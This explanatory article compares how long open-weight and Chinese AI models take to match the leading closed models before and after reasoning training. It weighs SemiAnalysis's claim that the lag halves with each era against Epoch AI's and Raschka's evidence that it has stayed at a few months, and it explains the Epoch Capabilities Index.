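# How long open-weight and rival models take to catch the leading AI model, before and after reasoning training

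## What a catch-up lag is and what changed in 2024

The catch-up lag is the time, usually some months, between the leading developer's language model reaching a level of capability and a follower's model matching it. Researchers measure the lag with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks, and focus mostly on followers whose models anyone can download.

Published measurements of the lag disagree, sometimes about a single model. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B for download on 23 July 2024. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put it 71 days behind the best closed model on that date. In November 2024 TIME reported, citing a study by the non-profit research organisation Epoch AI, that the same model had taken about 16 months to match the first version of OpenAI's GPT-4. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis of scores on the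 coding benchmark WeirdML, gives the longer figure some independent support, as it also puts the delay at more than a year. The two figures differ because they start from different closed models.

### Open and closed models

A trained language model is a long list of numbers called parameters or weights. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run. Its maker may still keep the training data and code secret, as Meta does with Llama, so Llama doesn't meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI. A closed model is available only through its maker's app or programming interface (API), so the maker can refuse a customer or withdraw the model.

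The frontier is the best score that any publicly available model has reached by a given date. The lag therefore excludes the time a model spends inside the company before release. GPT-4, for example, finished training 218 days before the public could use it, according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026).

### How training changed

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. The model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large corpus, and picks up grammar, facts and some problem-solving ability. For years, the dependable way to build a better model was to enlarge this stage with more parameters, text and chips. Few developers trying to catch up could afford that. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and that Meta used 3.8 × 10²⁵ to train Llama 3.1 405B.

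Post-training is everything developers do to a model after pretraining. They fine-tune it on examples of good answers and apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever scored well. When a program can check the answers, as with mathematics problems whose results are known or code that has to pass tests, the model can practise on huge numbers of problems with no person grading them.

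A reasoning model has learned, largely through such practice, to write out a long chain of thought, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. Traces are valuable to competitors because they contain the intermediate steps as well as the result. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, gives competitors worked examples of a behaviour they would otherwise have to discover how to produce.

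OpenAI released the first prominent reasoning model, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. Willison (2024), in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, wrote that day that the model hid its reasoning from users and was not a simple step up from GPT-4o, because its better reasoning came with significant trade-offs. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single capability score that Epoch AI fits statistically from many benchmarks, shows the size of the jump. GPT-4 scores 126, GPT-4o, released fourteen months later, scores 128, and o1-preview, released four months after that, scores 135. The contrast is partly due to OpenAI's priorities. As Cloutier and colleagues point out, the company built GPT-4o to make GPT-4 cheaper and faster, so a higher score was not its main aim.

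Developers have since applied the same kind of training to agentic tasks, which are multi-step jobs that a model does with tools, such as fixing software or researching on the web. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the Chinese company's newest model is its earlier Kimi K3 with much more post-training, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of work.

This shift could plausibly shorten the lag. Followers can learn a training method from papers, from staff who change jobs and through distillation, while a pretraining run needs chips that they may be unable to buy. But Moonshot's account also shows that post-training is itself coming to require a lot of computing power, which would make it harder to copy cheaply.

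### Months and points

A catch-up lag is the time between the leading model reaching a benchmark score and a follower matching it. A score gap is the difference in benchmark points between the two models on one date. Epoch AI measured both for open-weight models up to October 2025 and found an average lag of 3.5 months and an average score gap of 7 points. The 90% confidence intervals were wide, at 1.1 to 5.3 months and 0 to 14 points.

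The leader's speed connects the two quantities. If the follower stands today where the leader stood some months ago, the score gap equals that number of months multiplied by the points the leader has gained per month since then. With invented numbers:

| | Leader's pace | Catch-up lag | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier date | 1 point a month | 6 months | 6 points |
| Later date | 3 points a month | 4 months | 12 points |

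At the later date, the follower's lag is two months shorter, but its score gap is twice as large. When the leader slows down, the score gap can narrow while the lag gets longer.

In real data, too, points do not convert to days at a fixed rate. Raschka compared models on 3 December 2026 using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The leader was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 31 points below it and 93 days behind the closed frontier. Amazon's open-weight Ergo was 45 points below the leader and 177 days behind the closed frontier. Ergo's gap was about one and a half times Kimi's in points but nearly double in days.

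Analysts can also count months in two directions. A backward-looking lag is the time since a closed model first reached the score that the best open model has now. A forward-looking lag runs from a closed model's release until the first open model matches it, so it isn't yet known for the newest closed models.

### Who is behind whom

Commentators often mix up three comparisons: open models against closed ones, Chinese models against American ones, and closed rivals against the closed leader.

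Comparison between the US and China dominates policy debate. In July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) described American officials taking comfort from estimates that China was six to twelve months behind, and cited an April US government assessment that put DeepSeek's newest model about eight months behind. Kimi K3 prompted the headline by finishing ahead of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in one public ranking. But Opus 4.8 had stopped being Anthropic's flagship in June, and Raschka puts Kimi K3 at 95 days behind the closed frontier when its weights were released.

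According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones on the ECI by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. That is about twice the average lag it found between open and closed models. One reason is that Meta is American, so a strong Llama release shortened the open lag but not the Chinese one. Epoch AI also applied a stricter test to Chinese models, which had to come within one point of the American score, whereas an open model only had to be statistically indistinguishable from the closed one.

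Until 2024, most leading open models were Meta's. Since 2025, most have been Chinese, from companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and Z.ai. Epoch AI observes that nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight while frontier American models are closed, which is why people now treat the open-closed and Chinese-American comparisons as one. The two still differ in some cases, since Alibaba offers some of its strongest models only through an API, and Ergo is both American and open.

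The lag for a single release can depend on whether it is counted to the model's API launch or to the publication of its weights. Moonshot AI put Kimi K3.1 Pro on its API on 23 October 2026, as Willison (2026) noted at the time in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, and published the weights on 4 November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirms that sequence. Raschka counts a lag of 64 days to the publication of the weights. The lag is 52 days if counted to the API launch, the date that a comparison between countries would use.

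Closed rivals also take time to catch up. Anthropic, a well-funded company that kept its weights private, still needed almost a year to match OpenAI's GPT-4. Its Claude 3 Opus, from March 2024, scores 127 on the ECI against GPT-4's 126. By October 2026 the field was far more crowded. Willison reported that Artificial Analysis gave 58 points to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 55 to Kimi K3.1 Pro, and 53 each to Claude Fable 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was about to become downloadable, was behind the leader but ahead of the best OpenAI and Google models on the list.

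### Releases to know

- June 2020: GPT-3 (OpenAI, closed), the 175-billion-parameter model that made the case for larger pretraining runs.
- 14 March 2023: GPT-4 (OpenAI, closed), the standard that followers spent the next year or more trying to reach.
- 23 July 2024: Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, open-weight), level with GPT-4o at 128 points on Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B* page.
- 12 September 2024: o1-preview (OpenAI, closed), the start of the reasoning period.
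- 20 January 2025: DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek, open-weight), the Chinese reply to o1, which also relied on reinforcement learning.
- 24 November 2025: Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic, closed), for many specialists the start of the agentic period.
- 4 November 2026: Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI, open-weight), the leading open model as of early December 2026.

### Why the length of the lag matters

While no downloadable model can match a closed model, the closed model's maker has few competitors on price and can earn money from its lead. Once an open-weight model catches up, any company with enough chips can sell the same ability. Cloutier and colleagues judge that Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.3 can do many of the coding and agentic tasks that took Anthropic past $65 billion in annualised revenue. There is already pressure on prices. By Willison's comparison, Moonshot AI charges half as much for Kimi K3.1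 Pro as Anthropic does for Claude Opus 5.5.

However, the leader can keep earning money for some time after a rival matches its score. Kimi K3 may beat Claude Fable 5 on the benchmarks Cloutier and colleagues chose, but they still prefer Fable for their daily work, partly because Anthropic has built better products around it.

The lag is also a warning period, because whatever a closed model can do today, a downloadable one will probably do some months later. Once a downloadable model is released, its maker cannot recall it. Meta's licence for Llama forbids military use, but TIME noted that such terms are hard to enforce once people have the files. The Epoch AI researchers who estimated the 16-month lag called it "a window for policymakers and AI labs" to assess new capabilities before they spread.

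In hacking skills, open-weight models now trail the leading models by about half a year. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported the UK AI Security Institute's estimate of four to seven months, and added that users can strip the safeguards from a model they have downloaded. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page listed six to seven months, with GLM 5.3 as the strongest open model. The page also summarises an experiment in which GLM 5.3 used security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

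Whether the gap is widening or narrowing matters to regulators as much as its current size. Elizabeth Seger of the think tank Demos told TIME that if the gap keeps widening, governments can concentrate on closed models, because new dangers will appear there first and there is a company to regulate. If it narrows, they have to decide whether and how to regulate open development, which has no central entity responsible for it.

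### Three readings of the record

Cloutier and colleagues argue that the lag is shrinking, with open models taking about half as long to catch up in each new era as in the one before. Epoch AI's averages suggest that the lag has been fairly steady, at three months between January 2023 and October 2025 and four months from January to May 2026. Other analysts argue that the lag was shortest when DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025 and has grown since.

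## The view that followers catch up faster in each era

The fullest case for a shrinking lag comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI. In August 2026, its analysts Cloutier and colleagues split the history of language models into three eras and timed how long open-weight models took to match an early closed leader in each. The lag works out at about 17 months for the first era, that of ever-larger pretraining runs, and they put it at 8.5 months for the reasoning era and 4.8 months for the agentic era that followed. They concluded that open models take half as long to catch up in each new era, and called the trend "remarkably consistent".

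### Why each era has its own benchmarks

Cloutier and colleagues think it would be a mistake to compare models from 2023 and 2026 on a single set of benchmarks, because a benchmark only distinguishes the best models for a while. Its makers choose questions that separate the models of the day, and developers then work on those skills until the best models get nearly everything right. For example, school word problems can't rank two models that can each repair a large codebase, and a repair test couldn't rank two models from 2023, because both would probably fail it.

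Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, describes much the same change in developers' priorities. Just after ChatGPT's release, he says, they focused on chat, mathematics and simple code. Through 2025 they moved to harder coding and agentic tasks, and their reinforcement learning shifted from checking models' answers to having models practice in complex software environments.

For the early scaling era (2022 to 2024), Cloutier and colleagues used four tests:

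- GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems
- HumanEval, which asks for single short functions of code
- TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz
- MMLU-Pro, multiple-choice questions on academic subjects

Their reasoning-era tests included AIME, an American mathematics competition, and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of obscure expert-level questions. For the agentic era they chose Terminal-Bench 2.1 (work at a computer's command line), DeepSWE (software engineering), BrowseComp-Plus (research) and τ³-banking (knowledge work in a banking setting). They favoured newer tests for this era to reduce the chance that a model had memorised the answers.

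They admit they picked the tests partly by personal taste. They kept Humanity's Last Exam, despite its many known faults, because it defined its era and had no close substitute. They dropped SWE-bench Pro, an equally popular and faulty coding test, because DeepSWE covers similar ground.

The analysts ran most of the tests themselves and took the rest from Artificial Analysis and from the public DeepSWE leaderboard. They ran each open model on the software and hardware of its release date, with its maker's recommended settings. Using software from the release date is sensible, since better software written later could raise an old model's scores.

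To combine the tests, they set the best result of the era to 100, scored every other model relative to it, and averaged the results with equal weight:

composite score = average over the era's benchmarks of (100 × model's score ÷ best score in the era)

Suppose the best model of an era gets 90% on one test and 20% on another. A rival that gets 45% and 10% has half the leader's result on each, so it scores 50 on both tests and 50 on the composite. If the rival then gains five percentage points on the easier test, its score there rises by less than 6, but the same gain on the harder test raises its score there by 25. A hard exam can therefore dominate the composite, which is a problem when the analysts themselves acknowledge the exam's faults.

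### The three intervals

Meta's Llama-2-70B, released in mid-2023, was the first open model to come anywhere near the leaders, scoring 39.9 on the early-scaling composite against 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. The French company Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B raised hopes for open models in December 2023, but OpenAI moved further ahead with GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. Open models did not pass GPT-3.5 Turbo until July 2024, when Llama 3.1 405B scored 86.

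The reasoning era began with a smaller gap. DeepSeek-R1 came out about four months after o1-preview and trailed it by 12.1 points, whereas Llama-2-70B had trailed GPT-3.5 Turbo by 35.8. Cloutier and colleagues compare the two gaps, but each era has its own scale, so the ratio between them doesn't reliably show how much smaller the second gap was. In May 2025 DeepSeek's updated R1-0528 scored 78 and closed the gap. In the agentic era Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 with a score of 56.3.

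| Era | Closed model | Open-weight model that matched it | Catch-up lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo, 1 March 2023 | Llama 3.1 405B, 23 July 2024 | 510 days (16.8 months) |
| Reasoning | o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | DeepSeek R1-0528, 28 May 2025 | 258 days (8.5 months) |
| Agentic | Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | Kimi K2.6, 20 April 2026 | 147 days (4.8 months) |

The agentic dates come from Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5* page and from Artificial Analysis, and they reproduce the 4.8 months.

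The length of the first interval depends on which date is used for GPT-3.5 Turbo's arrival. The table counts from when OpenAI opened the model to developers, which Fortune (2023) covered on 1 March 2023. But OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* described it as the same model that ran ChatGPT, which had been public since the end of November 2022. Counting from then gives nearly 20 months. The first fall is almost exactly a halving if counted from the API release, since 258 days is 50.6% of 510, and more than a halving if counted from ChatGPT's launch. The second fall is a little less than a halving, since 4.8 months is 56% of 8.5 months.

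Using GPT-4 instead of the GPT-3.5 Turbo API would hardly change the first interval, because GPT-4 came out two weeks later. Epoch AI estimated that Llama 3.1 405B took about 16 months to match GPT-4.

Raschka's measurements also give this view some support. They use one fixed scale for backward-looking lags over the whole period. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at release, Kimi K3 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 64, so the lag of these leading Chinese releases halved in under two years. But Llama 3.1 405B, a flagship, was only 71 days behind in July 2024, before any of them came out, which breaks the downward trend. Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind in December 2026, though it matters less here because it wasn't the best open model when it appeared.

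The 71 days start on the day GPT-4o was released, so Llama counts as equal to GPT-4o on Raschka's scale. But on the SemiAnalysis composite, Llama scored 86, well below GPT-4o's 95.5.

### Why copying might get faster

Cloutier and colleagues explain the pattern as a cycle. A leading company finishes a promising piece of research, uses it to train a model and jumps ahead. Other developers work out which advances mattered, reverse-engineer them, build them into their own models and close the gap. Then someone makes the next advance. They write that "nothing stays secret forever", especially when rivals can use distillation.

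The history of o1 fits this account, because followers had a good idea of OpenAI's direction before they saw the product. Two hints were OpenAI's paper on rewarding a model for the individual steps of its reasoning and its hiring of Noam Brown, a researcher known for game-playing AI. According to the analysts, every major lab was publishing research by mid-2024 on test-time compute, or letting a model do more calculation while it answers.

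A cycle of this kind explains why a lead doesn't last, but not why each lead should last half as long as the one before. Followers may be catching up sooner partly because the leaders are improving faster. Epoch AI finds that the frontier rose by 6 ECI points a year with non-reasoning models and by 14 a year after the first reasoning models appeared. A follower that always stayed 7 points behind would have been 14 months behind at the old pace and 6 months behind at the new one. Keeping the gap constant would still have been an achievement, because the follower would have had to more than double its own pace.

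The release schedule supports the same conclusion. By Cloutier and colleagues' count, the leading labs released a new model every 213 days on average in the early scaling era, every 120 days in the reasoning era and every 51 days in the agentic era, when OpenAI and Anthropic led. Dividing each era's catch-up lag by its average release interval gives 2.4, 2.2 and 2.9 releases. Followers matched Opus 4.5 in far fewer months than GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the leaders had time to release at least as many new models in the meantime, so the open alternative was about as many versions out of date in 2026 as in 2024.

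### How much depends on the starting model

Three intervals give only two ratios, and the analysts chose which models mark the start and end of each interval. They say their choices reflect a general consensus among experts and that they tested both candidates where experts disagreed. But other reasonable choices change the trend considerably.

The agentic era is the clearest case. Cloutier and colleagues start it with Opus 4.5 because most experts do, citing the model's reliability. But GPT-5.2, OpenAI's flagship at the time, scored higher on Cloutier and colleagues' own agentic tests. They set that result aside because the higher score didn't make GPT-5.2 better to use. Epoch AI also ranked Opus 4.5 second on the ECI at release. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 took 6 months to pass GPT-5.2, with a score of 72.4. A fall from 8.5 months to 6 is about 30%, well short of a halving.

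Within the early scaling era, followers caught the last leading model much faster than the first. The analysts count GPT-4o, released in May 2024, as matched that December by DeepSeek V3, which scored 94.1 points to GPT-4o's 95.5. That took about seven and a half months, less than the 8.5 months they give for the reasoning era.

The reasoning interval is also open to question. *How far behind are open models?* puts it at 4.3 months by treating the original R1 as o1-preview's equal. The estimates may differ partly because of which version of o1 the SemiAnalysis team could test. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, the company shut off o1-preview in July 2025, a year before the study. The full version of o1, dated 17 December 2024, was still running in August 2026. Cloutier and colleagues say they ran closed models on fixed API versions. Unless they had older results or special access,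 they probably tested the December model, which scores 143 on the ECI against 135 for o1-preview. R1-0528 would then have matched the December model rather than o1-preview, whose release starts the interval. Counting from the December release gives only 5.3 months.

GPT-3.5 Turbo raises a similar problem, because OpenAI had retired its March and June 2023 versions by September 2024. If the later versions were better, an open model may have caught the original before July 2024. Llama 3.1 405B also beat GPT-3.5 Turbo by more than 10 points, so a weaker open model may have matched it earlier.

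| Era | SemiAnalysis choice | Another possible choice |
|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo: 16.8 months | GPT-4o, matched by DeepSeek V3: 7.5 months |
| Reasoning | o1-preview: 8.5 months | Full o1, matched by R1-0528: 5.3 months |
| Agentic | Claude Opus 4.5: 4.8 months | GPT-5.2, matched by GLM-5.2: 6 months |

The right-hand column is as selective as the left, and it shows no halving. The SemiAnalysis trend depends mostly on its long first interval. It seems fairly safe to say that followers took over a year to match the leaders of early 2023 and have usually taken well under a year since. The evidence for a further halving between the reasoning and agentic eras is much weaker.

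With so few intervals, a single release can also move the result by months. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick disappointed in spring 2025, and DeepSeek's update to R1 that May ended o1's lead on the composite.

Extending such a trend into the future is even riskier. Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* projected a shrinking lag on one index until it reached zero. On that day, Raschka used a different index and found the best open model 93 days behind.

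### Matching a score and matching a model

In at least one case, Cloutier and colleagues also don't follow their own composite. They still prefer Claude Fable 5 to Kimi K3, which scores higher. They cite Anthropic's better products, and they say public benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for real work because a developer can train on practice environments built to closely resemble the test.

A wider set of tests gives a different ranking. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) examines the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot AI published for Kimi K3. The model beat Fable 5 on 12 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's older Opus 4.8 on 30. Moonshot had a strong incentive to choose tests that suited its model, so 12 out of 35 is hard to reconcile with a claim that it had caught Fable 5.

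The same doubt applies to the 4.8-month figure for Opus 4.5. According to commentary on the website of PodRocket, a software podcast, no open model matched Opus 4.5 in practice five to six months after it became popular in Anthropic's coding tool, and one might take a year or more to do so.

People now use open models on a large scale, which wasn't true in early 2025. Cloutier and colleagues write that nobody did economically valuable work with R1, despite the excitement about it. By August 2026 Fireworks, a company that runs AI models for customers, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. This suggests that open models had become good enough for a lot of paid work. It can't show that they had caught up with the leading model, because some of this use must be due to low prices.

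### Models held back before release

A last objection is that measuring the lag from public release dates starts the count too late. If Anthropic and OpenAI spend longer on safety testing than Moonshot AI and Z.ai do, the closed models are already old when they are released, and the measured lag is too short. The halving of the lag would then partly reflect greater caution at the leading labs.

Cloutier and colleagues reply that such delays aren't new and haven't grown. OpenAI held GPT-4 for 218 days after training it. They estimate that the delay for Fable 5 was about half as long, at 114 days. For this estimate, they treat Mythos as the model behind Fable 5 and assume that Anthropic finished training it in mid-February 2026.

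This answers the objection to the trend reasonably well, although neither GPT-4 nor Fable 5 is one of the three models from which the lags are measured. If the delay between the end of training and release had been as long for GPT-3.5 Turbo as for GPT-4, and as long for Opus 4.5 as for Fable 5, the lag counted from the end of training would have fallen from about 24 months to between 8 and 9, a decline nearly as steep. However, a delay of 114 days would increase the current lag of 4.8 months by more than three quarters.

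## The view that the lag has stayed at a few months

Cloutier and colleagues used different tests for each era, so their scores from different eras aren't comparable. The case for a steady lag relies on indexes that put every model on one scale. Epoch AI's averages of three and four months come from one such index, and Raschka's lags at release come from another. In February 2026, Lambert put the gap at about six months and thought it was holding steady.

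### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

No single benchmark can rank both GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5, so an index has to compare models that took different tests. Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, compares students who sat different exams by estimating exam difficulty and student ability together. The ECI uses the same approach to compare language models across 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Google DeepMind funded the paper behind the method, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), and some of its researchers helped write it, but Epoch AI owns the index.

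Each model has one number, its ability, which is its ECI score. Each benchmark has two. Its difficulty is the ability at which a model should score 50%, and its slope is how sharply scores rise around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* combines them in a logistic formula:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

WeirdML, the coding test, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21.

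| Model's ability (ECI) | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Suppose one model has been tested only on WeirdML and scored 39%, and another has been tested only on ARC-AGI and scored 72%. These scores can't be compared directly because they come from different tests. The formula gives the first model an ECI score of 140 and the second 150, and predicts that the second would score 59% on WeirdML.

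Epoch AI estimates the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes together with the models' abilities, choosing the values that best explain all the scores it has collected. Models that have taken several benchmarks allow it to compare those benchmarks. If the same models do well on one and badly on another, the second is probably harder, and Epoch AI can then place a model that has taken only one of them. In practice, however, it gives a model an ECI score only if at least four of the model's benchmark results fall between 10% and 90%, since results near either end reveal little about its ability.

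The units are arbitrary. The formula uses only the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty would not change the predictions. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. When it launched the index, Epoch AI noted that a gain of 5 points went with roughly a doubling of the time horizon measured by the evaluation organisation METR, which is the length of task a model completes half the time. By that rule of thumb, a model 8 points behind the leader could handle tasks about a third as long.

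Scores also change after a model's release, because Epoch AI refits the whole index as new results come in. DeepSeek's R1-0528 had 139.6 points in October 2025 and 142.0 in September 2026, although the model hadn't changed.

### Epoch AI's two averages

For its first study, in October 2025, Epoch AI plotted the best closed score and the best open score over time. It measured the gap between the two lines in months at each score level, and in points on each date. The gap averaged 3.5 months, which Epoch AI's headline gives as three, and 7 points, about the difference between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.

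The lag varied widely around this average. By Epoch AI's count, open models took about 14 months to catch GPT-4, with DeepSeek-V2 matching it in May 2024. A few months later, Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the gap stayed closed until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

In its second study, Epoch AI measured the lag for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It took the best open model on each day and found the most recent date on which the closed frontier was not clearly better than that model. The lag averaged four months, and the score gap averaged 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11 points.

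Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described this gap as "widening slightly", but the figures are too uncertain to show that. The 90% interval for the earlier lag ran from 1.1 to 5.3 months, which includes four months. The methods also differ. Averaging over score levels gives more weight to delays that cover many points, while averaging over days gives more weight to delays that last a long time.

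Four months is also somewhat short for a gap of 8 points. The closed frontier has gained about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, and at that pace 8 points take nearly seven months. Most of the difference comes from Epoch AI's lenient definition of a match. Under a strict definition, the average lag would be six months.

Missing scores can also distort the most recent part of the record. In October 2025, the best open model with an ECI score was R1-0528, about 10 points behind GPT-5. Epoch AI warned that the true gap was probably smaller, because several newer open models hadn't taken enough benchmarks to get a score. Its September 2026 scores confirmed this, with DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which was already out in October 2025, only about 5 points behind the best closed model of that month.

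### Before and after o1

Neither average is enough to determine whether reasoning training changed the lag. The first covers January 2023 to October 2025, which includes about 20 months before o1-preview and 13 months after it, so it would hide a change between the two periods. The second covers only the later period, so it gives no earlier lag to compare against.

The table gives a rough comparison of the best closed and open models at six-month intervals, based on the September 2026 scores. The lag is the time since a closed model first scored at least as high as the best open one. It does not account for statistical uncertainty.

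| Date | Best closed model | Best open-weight model | Score gap | Backward-looking lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2024 | GPT-4 (126.2) | Mixtral 8x7B (118.0) | 8.2 points | 9.6 months |
| 1 July 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130.0) | Qwen2-72B (125.3) | 4.7 points | 15.6 months |
| 1 January 2025 | o1 (142.7) | DeepSeek V3 (133.1) | 9.6 points | 3.6 months |
| 1 July 2025 | o3-pro (147.5) | R1-0528 (142.0) | 5.5 points | 6.4 months |
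| 1 January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro (155.1) | DeepSeek-V3.2 (146.5) | 8.6 points | 8.5 months |
| 1 July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (162.5) | GLM-5.2 (152.0) | 10.5 points | 7.4 months |

On these dates, the score gap stayed between about 5 and 10 points both before and after o1. The lag was about 10 to 16 months on the two dates before o1 and about 4 to 9 months on the four dates after it. A similar gap in points meant a shorter lag after o1 because the leader's score was rising more than twice as fast. The drop is evidence against the view that the lag in months has been steady since 2023.

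But the early figures are sensitive to small differences in score. On 23 July 2024, three weeks after the second date in the table, Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, which scores 129.0, and the lag fell from nearly 16 months to about one. The closed frontier had gained less than 4 points between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so a gain of the same size in the best open model cut the lag by more than a year. The uncertainty in a single ECI score from that period is larger than that gain. Llama 3.1 405B's 90% interval runs from 124.7 to 130.8, and its lower end is below GPT-4's score.

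Lags in the reasoning period are less erratic because the frontier has moved faster, so each point corresponds to fewer days. They still rose from 3.6 months at the start of 2025 to 8.5 months a year later, before Kimi K3 brought the lag below five months in late July 2026. "A few months" is a fair description of the lag throughout the period since o1, but calling it "steady" is fair only if that allows for swings of four or five months.

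### Lags at release

Raschka's figures provide a check from outside Epoch AI. He used Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which is designed for comparisons over time, because the company's usual index changes its tests from version to version. The lags at release were 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3, 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 175 for Amazon Ergo. Their average of 107 days, or three and a half months, is very close to Epoch AI's averages, even though the index and the counting method are different. The agreement is partly luck, since five releases are a small sample.

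Measuring lags at release also makes open models look closer than they are most of the time, because the lag is usually smallest on the day a new open model comes out. It then grows by one day every day until another open model beats that one. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November 2026 and 93 days behind on 3 December, 29 days later. If open developers released a leading model every four months, each two months behind at release, the lag would grow from two months to six before each new release and average four. Release-day lags should therefore be lower than Epoch AI's daily average, if both use the same rule for deciding when one model has matched another.

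### Why a steady lag is surprising

Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, argued that open models were not speeding up relative to the best closed ones and that the gap of about six months was "holding steady". Every four to six months, he wrote, a new release sets off misleading excitement that open models are closer than ever to the leaders, as Z.ai's GLM-5 did in February. He thought a continued lag of six to nine months was by far the most likely future.

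He was surprised that the gap hadn't grown. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have far more computing power for research, buy more training data and learn from many more users. He and many other specialists would have expected these advantages to widen the companies' lead.

Epoch AI's estimates of training compute suggest that some of that spending achieved little. It estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, a closed model from July 2025. DeepSeek-V3.2, an open model from that December, took about 4.2 × 10²⁴, less than a hundredth as much, and scores within a point of Grok 4 on the ECI. Epoch AI labels the Grok estimate speculative, but it would have to be wrong by a very large factor to change the conclusion. However, DeepSeek had five more months to learn from other developers' work.

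Lambert suggested one possible explanation, that performance rises with the logarithm of computing power. If so, each tenfold increase in compute improves performance by about the same amount, however much compute a developer already uses. A company with ten times its rival's compute would be ahead by that amount. Its lead would stay the same if both companies' compute grew at the same rate, and would widen only if its own grew faster.

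In July, after Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, he added other reasons in Interconnects. He wrote that catching up is cheaper than inventing the next method, and that Chinese developers have had fewer customers to serve, which leaves more of their chips free for training. These developers have also become more efficient. Moonshot AI reported that Kimi K3's design and training methods turned compute into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as Kimi K2's.

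The ease of catching up is probably the best of these explanations for a lag that stays within limits. A developer that falls further behind has more published methods and stronger models to learn from, so it can improve quickly. As it gets close to the leader, it has less to copy and must do more of its own research. This would tend to pull the lag back towards some middle value, although the argument doesn't establish whether that value is six months or any other number.

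In the same July article, Lambert lowered his estimate of the gap from "the debated 6-9 months" to "say 3-5 months", because of Kimi K3. Both figures were informal judgements, so the change doesn't prove that the true lag halved in five months. But it does make his February article better evidence for the absence of a runaway lead than for a constant lag.

### The lag between China and the United States

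In Epoch AI's comparison of Chinese and American models, the lag has averaged seven months. The longest was 14 months, ending in May 2024, when a Chinese model first caught up with GPT-4. DeepSeek-V2 ended the longest lag between open and closed models at the same time, so both comparisons have the same maximum lag.

When Epoch AI made the comparison, no Chinese model had yet passed OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. On the September 2026 scores, the first to pass it was Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, a little over nine months after o3 came out. Kimi K3 passed GPT-5.4 less than five months after that model's release in March 2026. Two intervals can't establish a trend, but a lag that varies from under five months to over nine isn't very steady.

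### What an average can hide

The most serious weakness of the steady view is that an average lag can stay flat while the lags on different tasks move in opposite directions. Suppose open models are six months behind on both short coding problems and long professional tasks. If the first lag falls to three months and the second rises to nine, the average is still six. Someone using that average to predict when a cheap coding model will be available would be off by three months, as would someone using it to plan for the spread of more advanced skills.

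The ECI has this problem because it gives each model a single ability score. Epoch AI gives the example of a model that performs at a 160-point level in mathematics but scores 155 overall because it is weaker elsewhere. A follower that concentrates on the skills tested by popular benchmarks can also raise its ECI without improving as much at other work. Epoch AI reports some evidence that makers of open models do this more aggressively than makers of closed ones. If so, both of Epoch AI's averages for the lag are too low.

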